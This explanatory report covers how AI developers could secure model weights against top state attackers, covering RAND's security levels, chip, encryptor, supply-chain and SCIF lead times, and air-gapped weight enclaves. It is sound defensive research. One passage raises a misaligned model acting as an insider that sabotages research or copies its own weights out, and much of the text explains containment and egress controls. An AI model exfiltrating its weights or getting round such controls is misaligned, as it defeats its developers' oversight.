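# How long it takes to secure AI model weights against top state attackers, and why the work must start before the need is proven

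## What would it take to stop the strongest state attackers?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a large network of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs become useful. The numbers hold what the model has learned, and they are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without its owner's limits.

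Model weights are expensive to produce and cheap to use, which is most of the reason anyone would steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard treatment of the problem, by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model from scratch would also require the training data and many specialised techniques. A thief who already has the weights needs computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. At 2024 prices, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the stolen file.

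The owner can't rely on its safeguards after a theft either. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training. The company's monitoring also doesn't cover models running on the thief's own machines.

Model weights are fairly easy to guard in one respect, because they are big. The most capable models already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. It suggests letting researchers work with the weights only on a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 gigabytes a year, a one-terabyte file would take nearly three centuries to leak. The real margin is smaller because a compressed copy that keeps only four bits of each number still works decently, and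 a quarter of a model built from separate "expert" parts might already be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the file is at least ten times smaller than it looks. A file one-tenth the size would still take 28 years to leak. These estimates hold only if that server is the sole way out, so a forgotten second copy on a badly protected machine would defeat the limit.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the weights report, found that the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress have no natural "size defense". The core of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Such knowledge is also spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A thief can use stolen weights at once. Using a stolen training method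 takes chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every later model, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they gather so much expensive work in one place, and partly because protecting them seemed more feasible.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's team built its framework mainly from interviews with experts. The methods chapter gives the number as 32, which matches its breakdown by profession, but the conclusion gives 31. The experts included security staff and other senior people from AI companies, national security officials, well-known figures from the security industry, and two specialists in insider threats, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages.

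The team used the interviews and the published literature to list 38 attack vectors, distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. It included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, capturing stray electronic signals, armed break-in and military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a USB cable that cost $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

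The experts then estimated how likely different attackers would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Getting a trained agent hired as an employee scores 1 for criminal groups, 3 for a routine operation by a leading state and 5 for a top-priority one. Bribery scores 4 even for criminal groups. Probably only states can use eight of the 38 methods, though a summary figure in the same report gives the number as about a dozen.

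These scores are less reliable than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. There is much better evidence that the attacks exist than there is for these estimated odds.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defines a security level (SL) to match each one.

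| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
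| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND put insiders in the third row, even though a disgruntled researcher has nothing like a million dollars, because defending against insiders takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate.

The same intelligence service can fit either of the last two rows, depending on the operation. A leading cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but it mounts OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, plans for OC5 operations. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), keeps RAND's figures for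 OC5, an effort comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion to spend. For comparison, North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on all its cyber operations.

The state has more to draw on than the billion, because it has paid for much of what it needs long before it picks a target. It may already have a stock of zero-days, software flaws unknown to the vendor. It can also intercept communications and give its people legal cover. The thousand people have skills beyond hacking. While one team studies the exact network equipment a company uses, another could be tampering with a supplier's products, and a third could be befriending an engineer. The recruiter need not admit to working for a government. RAND notes that a recruiter can offer an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast a scheme that supposedly slows it down.

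Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose model could help build a better one. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model, and might spend that much on one company. For that reason, the draft standard covers more than RAND's report did. It also covers research software, the data that goes into a model, and the model's outputs, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft.

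### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 each add

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, done thoroughly. For the higher levels, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if it would still hold if every other layer failed, and testers must treat the failure of any single layer as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days. A criminal group may get hold of one occasionally, but a top state operation can produce them steadily, so a defender has to expect several layers to fail.

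At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker has access it did not expect, perhaps as an employee. Staff no longer handle the weights as an ordinary file but use them through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard, and the benchmark allows only 20 people to make copies. Every employee gets a background check. The security team has at least two dozen members, or 5 percent of headcount if that is more.

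At SL4, the company stops relying on software at the most critical points. An intruder who takes over a machine can change a software setting that limits outgoing traffic, but cannot make a low-capacity cable carry more. RAND therefore wants hardware limits on every continuous connection out of the protected area, so that the total data leaving in a year stays below about 5 percent of the size of the weights. Each connection runs through simple, special-purpose chips that cannot execute arbitrary code. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted and shielded from the rest of the machine during processing. Phones and laptops stay outside the protected area. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of capable state hackers, and it can overrule product managers and executives.

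At SL5, the weights move onto an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any route, on storage media far too small to hold the model, and several people must approve each transfer. Nobody works on the system alone. Armed guards protect the area, and staff regularly check the machines for drill holes and swapped cables. If someone loses an encryption key, the data it protects are permanently lost, because a recovery procedure would give attackers another way in. When a critical system breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it within the rules.

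This is hard to reconcile with selling access to a model over the internet. For that use, RAND proposes a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no function for releasing them. It would resemble the tamper-resistant modules that already guard the most sensitive encryption keys. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device for AI models and left many engineering questions open, including how thousands of these devices would work together fast enough for a commercial service.

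RAND's goals are also worded more cautiously at the highest level. RAND defines SL3 and SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" their attackers. Even with eight layers and an air gap, it defines SL5 only as protection that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

### Could anyone build it?

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5, the security level meant to stop the strongest state attackers, was "currently not possible" and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the measures in place. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND had left out any measure that needed new research or might turn out to be infeasible, so the obstacle was development and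 construction, some of which it warned might take years.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) has since narrowed that verdict, concluding that developers can now build SL5 facilities with proven technologies, provided the facilities only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and links them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Because these facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. None has been built yet, and the next step is detailed design and prototyping. A facility with fixed software would be little help to a laboratory that trains new models and changes its code every day.

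For that wider task, Thiergart and colleagues still list as open questions whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a top state attacker.

### How far the experts disagreed

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed only on the details of SL3. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, including states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both views imply that SL5 isn't worth paying for, either because SL3 is enough or because SL5 wouldn't stop the strongest attackers.

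Neither extreme is very convincing. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so optimists who reason from published cases will underestimate the attacker. The pessimists may well be right that a state willing to spend without limit would get in eventually, but a defence can still be worth having if it defeats most attempts or makes them slower and more expensive. Either side would probably struggle to prove its case, because no test team has a billion dollars and several years, and a state that succeeds has good reason to keep it secret.

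Some of the narrower disputes matter just as much. One group insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while another called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the case for guarding weights rests on capping outgoing data, but RAND reports "heated debate" about these caps. Some considered them very useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. In the later study of algorithmic ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, whose views differed partly by career background. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential. The former intelligence people presumably know more about what states can do, but they also come from institutions that have always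 worked in such rooms.

There was firm agreement on the value of solid, modern security foundations and the promise of confidential computing. Beyond that, the SL5 list is best read as a considered guess about what would be enough. Any estimate of how long SL5 takes to build is also uncertain, because it depends on which measures belong on the list.

A second unknown for a company deciding whether to start building is how hard alignment will be, meaning how hard it is to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. This matters for security because a misaligned model could itself act as an insider, sabotaging research or trying to copy its own weights outside the company. Thiergart argues that strong containment could not hold a vastly superhuman system indefinitely but could give developers time to find better solutions. That time could be very valuable if alignment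 proves hard.

Nobody yet knows how hard it will be to stop the strongest state attackers, and the evidence may come late. Many companies' safety policies call for stronger protection once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. That works only if the protection can be ready by then. Lead time is the time from deciding to build a protection to having it work. Warning time is the time from the first convincing evidence that a protection is needed to the day it is needed. If the lead time for SL5 is longer than the warning time, a company that waits for proof will finish too late. It could instead separate preparation, which builds the ability to reach SL5, from activation, which switches SL5 on and accepts the daily burdens it brings. Should developers begin preparing for SL5 now, before anyone can show that they will have to activate it?

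## Why does the hardware take years?

A company can hire guards and rewrite its software on its own schedule, but it usually buys its AI chips from someone else. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first draft of their SL5 standard to measures that a company has to plan years ahead. Several of these belong in the chip, so its designers must include them before manufacturing begins. A developer that asks later has to wait for a later generation of chips because, in the draft's words, "influence over roadmaps cannot be gained retroactively."

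AI models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company NVIDIA is the dominant supplier. Accelerators sit in servers controlled by an ordinary computer, the host, whose central processor (CPU) loads data onto them and controls what they run. In a normal server the host can read the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can get the weights. The draft standard therefore calls for accelerators that can protect themselves against the host.

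### What the standard asks of a chip

The protection starts with a root of trust, a small part of the chip on which every other safeguard depends. The manufacturer builds a secret key into it that no software on the host can read. When the chip starts up, it loads only firmware, the built-in software that operates it, that carries the manufacturer's signature. It also signs a record of what it loaded, which a developer can check remotely before sending the weights, a step called attestation. Without these checks, an attacker could load altered firmware that switches off the other protections, or pass off a fake chip as a real one.

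Attacks at this depth are also hard to notice. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes how NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that compromising the underlying machines could affect a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result, but NVIDIA had little to gain from exaggerating it.

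The accelerator must also be able to lock the host out of its own memory. The accelerator controls this lock, and the host cannot override it even with full administrator rights. When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator shuts out the host before decrypting them. When results leave, it encrypts them before letting the host back in. Because of this order, an intruder who controls the host sees only encrypted data.

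Large models don't fit on one chip, so accelerators constantly exchange parts of the calculation. The draft standard requires them to identify each other without relying on the host and to encrypt everything they exchange, which stops an attacker from reading the data by tapping a cable. Software encryption would be far too slow, so the work needs dedicated circuits.

An accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them, so encryption can't protect them during the calculation. They sit unencrypted in the chip's computing cores and memory, where an attacker with physical access will try to read them. The standard therefore calls for tamper protection, which detects attempts to open or probe the chip and may respond by erasing its secrets. Chipmakers also have to protect against tampering during design and manufacture, because someone who alters a chip in the factory could add a backdoor that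 bypasses all the other defences.

The chip must also check a signature on every program before running it, including kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The check stops an intruder from running a program written to steal the weights, but not from misusing approved ones. For example, a compromised host might combine two legitimate operations, copying a block of memory and sending out a result, to send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They want chips to prevent it, and they found that current commercial chips have no mechanism to do so.

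### How far current chips fall short

NVIDIA's chips already have some of these features. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe a root of trust on the chip, firmware that must carry NVIDIA's signature, and encryption of data passing between the GPU and CPU. The system works only with an Intel or AMD CPU that has its own protected area. The CPU isolates a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and the GPU then joins it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, also describes a single protected domain that relies on both processors. An attacker who breaks the CPU's protection can therefore undermine the GPU's. Thiergart and colleagues' main objection to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is that its memory isolation and code checks both depend on the CPU.

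They also object, a little too broadly, that commercial products don't account for physical attacks. In its white paper, NVIDIA excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks and promises protection against "basic" ones, including devices that an attacker inserts between a processor and its memory to read the traffic.

That promise has looked weaker since October 2025, when researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using a device of this kind, which they built for less than $1,000, they recovered secret keys from machines running Intel's and AMD's protections. They showed that an attacker with such keys could pass off an unprotected NVIDIA system as a protected one. NVIDIA's promise about memory traffic therefore depended partly on protections from Intel and AMD, which both treat physical attacks of this sort as outside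 what their products are meant to stop. The attacker still needs physical access to the machine, but a top state operation may be able to get it by bribing a technician.

NVIDIA has made more progress on encrypting the links between chips. It removed this encryption from Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Blackwell can encrypt the links for up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA launched in January 2026, encrypts every connection in a rack, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and connections as one protected domain, and reports that it runs at up to 98 percent of the speed of an unprotected system.

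This is a large improvement, but it doesn't close the gap. NVIDIA now makes the CPUs itself, so a developer depends on fewer companies but still appears to have to trust the CPU. NVIDIA also makes no claim about physical tampering in its description. And a training cluster is much larger than a rack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, describes clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 Vera Rubin racks, and the traffic between racks needs protection too.

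Some other recent products mainly address a different worry, whether a developer can trust the company that owns the machines. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare-Metal lets an AI company run and verify dedicated servers while keeping their owner out. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme by the company OPAQUE that ties weights to particular hardware. The scheme's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

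A chip that doesn't need to trust the CPU seems possible. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls access to its own memory and its firmware checks the order of operations. But it takes years to get from a research design to hundreds of thousands of chips.

### From a request to a working chip

Designers have to include a security feature at the architecture stage, when they decide which functions get their own circuits. Engineers then work out the detailed design, simulate it and send the final version to the factory, a step called tapeout. A change takes more engineering time the later it comes, and after tapeout, adding a memory lock or an encryption engine requires a new version of the chip. Firmware updates can help only where the existing circuits allow it.

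Once a chip is designed, producing it can take up to 26 weeks, according to a 2021 estimate by the US Semiconductor Industry Association. Engineers then have to test the first samples, and if they find a serious fault, they must revise the design and make new samples.

NVIDIA's Rubin platform gives a rough idea of the total time. The company announced the name in June 2024, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on June 1, 2026 that Vera Rubin systems were entering volume production. In July, NVIDIA still described the platform as "ramping into full production". That makes two years from announcement to volume supply, and work on the architecture must have started earlier. Three to four years from a customer's request to large deliveries therefore seems a fair guess, though only two of those years are based on public dates and the rest is inference.

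Security features can also become available long after the chips themselves. NVIDIA began shipping Hopper GPUs in late 2022. It opened early access to their confidential computing in July 2023 and made it generally available in February 2024, more than a year after the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper described protected groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's (2025) software release notes from the same month listed Blackwell only in single-GPU modes. Encryption across a full rack reached volume production nearly three years after early access opened, even though the feature had many potential customers.

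A developer that asks at the end of 2026 for an accelerator independent of its CPU will be too late for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation. In March 2025, NVIDIA's roadmap placed the next new architecture, Feynman, in 2028. Feynman's designers have probably made most of the main decisions by now. If the request misses Feynman too, the chip could easily arrive after 2028 or 2029, when the SL5 Task Force wants this level of security to be achievable.

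Chipmakers may refuse to add security features even if AI developers ask early. Security circuits take up space on a chip and can slow it down, and most customers worry more about criminals or a prying cloud company than about a billion-dollar state operation. The draft standard tells developers to write the features into their purchase contracts. A few AI companies buy enough chips to be taken seriously, especially if they ask for the same features. Google designs its own AI chips, so it doesn't have to persuade a chipmaker, but it still has to do the design work.

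Tamper protection may take longest, because some of the knowledge isn't commercially available. RAND's Sella Nevo notes in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank, that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself because it is sensitive. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national effort that would, among other things, share such technology with industry and fund research on new hardware defences. The research would aim for at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which roughly means a component that works in realistic conditions. A chipmaker would still have to design the component into a product and manufacture it.

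Researchers also have a lot to learn about existing chips. IAPS consulted 21 experts and concluded that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a machine's power use or stray electromagnetic signals. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, so outside researchers have trouble checking this. A shielded building or rack can block some of these signals, but someone working inside the shielding could still measure them.

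### Certified encryptors

Network encryptors are much simpler devices. They scramble data before it leaves one site and unscramble it at another. The draft standard calls for at least two in a row, from different suppliers, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Because data must pass through all of them, a breakdown in any one can cut the link, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet settled how to provide backups.

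Each encryptor needs a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, at Level 3 or above of four levels. Level 3 includes requirements for protection against physical tampering. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and government reviewers then examine the results. Manufacturers usually allow one to two years for this, much of it spent waiting for a reviewer. The certificate covers specific versions of the product, so a significant change to the firmware can require another review.

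A developer can avoid most of that delay by buying encryptors that are already certified. It probably won't need exceptionally fast encryptors, because under the draft standard each protected area for weights stays inside one building and very large transfers travel on encrypted storage devices. The developer would still face the delay if it needed a new product, or if it could find only one suitable certified supplier and had to wait for a second to be certified.

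It is less clear whether Level 3 is good enough. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies stronger encryptors, known as Type 1, for the US government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that Type 1 encryptors may be preferable where the government cooperates, but don't settle whether commercial-grade encryptors can withstand a top state attacker. If they can't, the developer's wait will depend on how quickly it can get government help.

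### Checking the supply chain

A secure chip design is little use if someone alters the product on its way to the customer. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reports that the platform's supply chain spans more than 350 factories in 30 countries. IAPS warns that attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, and that AI data centres depend on some components made in China.

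The draft standard asks developers to list their suppliers, identify which are critical and assess them continuously. They must also use contracts to pass security requirements down to subcontractors. These arrangements have to exist before production starts, because production can't be supervised after it has happened. Replacing an untrustworthy supplier also means finding another that can make enough of the part, and for some parts there may not be one.

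It is hard to say how long all this would take. Nevo's two-to-three-year programme includes a government-led map of the AI supply chain that would follow components from manufacture to deployment, including their shipping routes. Getting the riskiest parts from new sources could take longer, because the mapping has to come first. The US Trusted Foundry programme, which provides vetted chip manufacturing, might help with some components, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

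Inspection on delivery can't make up for a late start. Under the standard, developers test a sample of accelerators to check that the memory lock works, attestation produces valid proofs and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is good at finding design faults, which every chip shares, but poor at finding a few chips that someone has altered deliberately. If an attacker has altered one chip in a thousand, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. A 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 3,000 chips, and inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. The standard also calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing of critical components before first use, which slows each delivery.

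### Can software replace a new chip?

Thiergart and colleagues suggest a way for developers to avoid part of the wait for chipmakers. Normally, the host sends an accelerator a long series of small programs called kernels, and an attacker who controls the host can abuse its freedom to choose them. Programmers can instead fuse many kernels into a larger one that does much of the calculation inside the chip and releases only the permitted result. The developer would check in advance that no fused kernel could leak the weights, alone or in combination with others, and would allow nothing else to run. This could work on existing chips, but the developer's own engineers would have to write and verify the fused kernels.

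The idea looks most practical for running a finished model, because the same calculations repeat for every request. RAND's design for inference-only data centres already assumes fixed software. Training is harder, because researchers keep changing the code and each change would need another check. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is probably harder still, because its purpose is to read out internal values and a verifier would have to tell a useful measurement from a leak. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such methods are feasible for each of these kinds of work.

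Fused kernels also depend on the CPU. On Blackwell, the check that only approved kernels run relies on the CPU's protected area. An attacker who breaks into that area may be able to bypass the check, however carefully the developer has verified the kernels. Fused kernels don't address unencrypted links or physical tampering either. They mainly replace the defence against composition attacks, which is one part of what a new chip would have to provide.

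Existing chips with fused kernels might still be good enough in a well-guarded building on an isolated network. An attacker would have trouble reaching the machines, and a hardware limit on outgoing data would slow any theft even after a break-in. RAND's view that developers can build SL5 inference facilities with proven technologies supports this. But SL5 is supposed to survive the failure of several defences, and a company that relies on building and network security to make up for weak chips has fewer defences left if an insider gets past it. It would make sense to start on fused kernels for finished models now and also give chipmakers the full list of requirements, since sending the list takes little effort and missing another chip generation could add years of delay.

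## Why do buildings and isolated networks take years?

A guarded building and an isolated network could make up for some weaknesses in today's chips, but a developer can't easily add either to a data centre that is already running. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by a US think tank, found that current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray electronic signals unless the site handles classified work. A developer that wants this protection has to look to the rules intelligence agencies follow.

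Thiergart and colleagues based the building requirements in their draft SL5 standard on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which since 2010 has governed the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle especially sensitive intelligence. Such a room is called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and it can be as small as a shipping container or fill a whole building. The draft standard applies some of the SCIF rules to every place with network access to the weights or to other protected secrets, including offices as well as data centres. A researcher in San Francisco who works with a protected model would therefore need to sit in a SCIF-like room.

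### What the rules ask of a building

The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure. In an ordinary office, a partition often stops at the suspended ceiling, so someone can climb over it. The US Department of Defense's building criteria, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), require walls that run from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above. Builders seal both sides of every gap around a pipe or cable. The draft SL5 standard also bans windows, except where safety codes require them.

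The enclosure has to keep people out and keep in the stray signals that side-channel attackers measure. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these leaks. Where a site needs full shielding, builders put a layer of foil inside the walls, cover the floor and ceiling with shielding material, and join all of it electrically so that there are no gaps. Doors are steel with a conductive seal, and the power and telephone lines have filters. Thiergart and colleagues add another shielded enclosure, built to an NSA specification, for the racks that hold weights, and they ban wireless devices throughout.

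People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. Sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the interior. Under the SCIF rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved locked containers, or within five if they are not. A server running a model probably falls under the five-minute rule, so the company would need guards on or very near the site.

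These rooms offer good but imperfect protection. The Department of Defense intends its sound criteria to stop people outside from accidentally overhearing a conversation, and doesn't claim they would defeat someone deliberately trying to record it. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) goes further, describing a well-built SCIF as "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques". Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705, with extra rules for AI data centres.

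### Why the planning comes before the walls

Much of the security work has to happen before construction starts. Under the Department of Defense criteria, a security manager writes a security plan for the project, and the official who will later approve the building must accept it before the owner awards a construction contract. The plan can cover who may work on the site and how the builders buy, ship and store materials. The manager also submits a TEMPEST checklist during planning, because a specialist must decide which countermeasures the site needs in time to budget for them.

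Inspectors also need to know what is inside the walls. The security manager visits during construction and may photograph the shielding and insulation before the builders cover them. A company that seeks approval after the building is finished won't have these records and may have to open the walls to prove what is in them.

The shielding is hard to add late because it only works as a complete shell. Any new hole for a cable or pipe can let signals out, so the Department of Defense suggests building an extra inner wall to protect the shield from later work. Shielding is manageable in an office, but an AI data centre needs so much power and cooling that far more cables, pipes and ducts cross the shell. Engineers need to design every crossing to keep the shield intact.

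### How long construction takes

One to two years is a reasonable estimate for a single secure facility. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation, the official approval to operate. Cushman & Wakefield is a property adviser and benefits when clients start early, but government committee minutes also describe long waits. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), which advises the US government on classified work in private industry, an industry member complained that accreditation still took 12 to 18 months.

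These figures don't fully agree. If accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months, planning and construction will often push the total past two years. People in the industry may mean different things by "accreditation", with some including part of the construction. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) warned that new requirements could double the usual 12 to 18 months. The NISPPAC complaint a year later suggests that the wait had neither doubled nor shortened.

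An AI company could avoid some of this wait by skipping the government's queue, because the draft SL5 standard lets the company's own chief security officer approve the building. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A security chief who reports to the same executives as the research teams may find it hard to fail a building that the company urgently wants to use.

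Computer networks can add a second wait after the room is built. *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), a study of US defence contractors by the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, found that companies typically have to finish the room, then connect the networks, and then get permission to operate the system. Fifteen companies reported that approval of their most sensitive computer systems took 6.7 months on average, and sometimes as long as three years. An AI company that certifies itself could do more of this in parallel, but it would still have to finish the building before it could test the complete system there.

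Most SCIFs are tiny compared with the sites where developers train their largest models. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it found that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity. The one-year figure is a projection by the AI company xAI for its Colossus 2 site. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates two to three years for a project costing $10 billion to $30 billion.

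Getting power to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets, but cites a national average of four years between asking a utility for a connection and receiving the power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Epoch AI counts from the start of construction, so its figures can miss time that a developer spends waiting beforehand.

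A developer that requested a new grid connection at the end of 2026 would therefore, on average, get power around the end of 2030. To meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, most developers would have to use sites that already have power or are well on the way to getting it. Shielding may add fairly little time to a two- or three-year project at one of those sites if it is planned early enough, but adding it after the walls are up requires a separate project.

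### Can a company convert an existing site?

The US government allowed almost four years to upgrade rooms that were already secure and whose owners already knew how to run a secure site. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence ordered the owners of older SCIFs, which are secure rooms for classified information, to bring them up to the current standard. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026) reports that owners had to identify the necessary upgrades by the end of 2025 and finish them by the end of 2028.

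Even so, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expected in *Leasing SCIF Space* that many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild because the new shielding belongs in the walls, ceilings and doors. A retrofit could cost more than rebuilding, and nobody could use the room during the work. An ordinary data centre would need more work than an existing SCIF.

In May 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield, the government withdrew the planning requirement behind the 2028 timeline and said a revised version of the rules was coming. As a result, we won't find out how many owners could have met the deadline. Anyone designing a SCIF at the end of 2026 also faces some risk that the rules will change before it opens.

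An existing building can sometimes be converted. The Department of Defense lets builders keep a wall if it is made of a substantial material such as brick or concrete. Foerschler, an engineer writing about SCIF construction, notes that a retrofit also saves the cost of new utility connections. Keeping the old connections is a large advantage when a new grid connection takes four years. But he says the electrical systems, computer equipment and ventilation would probably need replacing, and those account for most of what a company spends on a data centre.

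Armag's *How to "SCIF" a Modular Data Center* warns that converting even a small prefabricated data centre often means removing whole walls and taking the site offline, and that the converted site may still not be approved. Armag sells purpose-built units, so it has a reason to discourage conversions. But IAPS, which doesn't sell buildings, also concluded that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only option.

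A great deal depends on how much of the site needs shielding. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether each area holding weights needs its own rack, room or building, or how strongly the racks must block signals. If shielded racks can provide most of the protection, a developer might convert a data centre a few rows at a time. If the whole building needs a shield, the developer will probably have to build a new one. Settling this early would cost much less than shielding every building just in case.

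### An isolated network with a smaller one inside

The draft standard also requires a new kind of computer network. The outer part, which the draft calls the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, as in RAND's version of SL5. Researchers use it to develop models and run experiments. Although it is isolated, it can link several offices and data centres through encrypted connections.

The weights sit in smaller networks inside the outer one, called weight enclaves. Anything that needs direct access to the weights has to run there, including training, answering requests and studying a model's internals. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and researchers can't type in commands and see what happens. Any experiments that an AI model writes and runs itself take place in confined areas outside the enclave. An intruder who breaks into the outer network still has to cross another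 boundary to reach the weights.

This would change researchers' daily work. They are used to editing code, running it on a model and editing it again a few minutes later. Inside an enclave, each edit would have to be tested and signed before it could run. Bringing in outside data is slow too, because all of it must wait in a physically separate area until the company has screened it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The company has to build and test all these systems, and adapt its research tools to them, before it can disconnect from the internet without stopping work.

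The last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, like the caps RAND proposed. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take.

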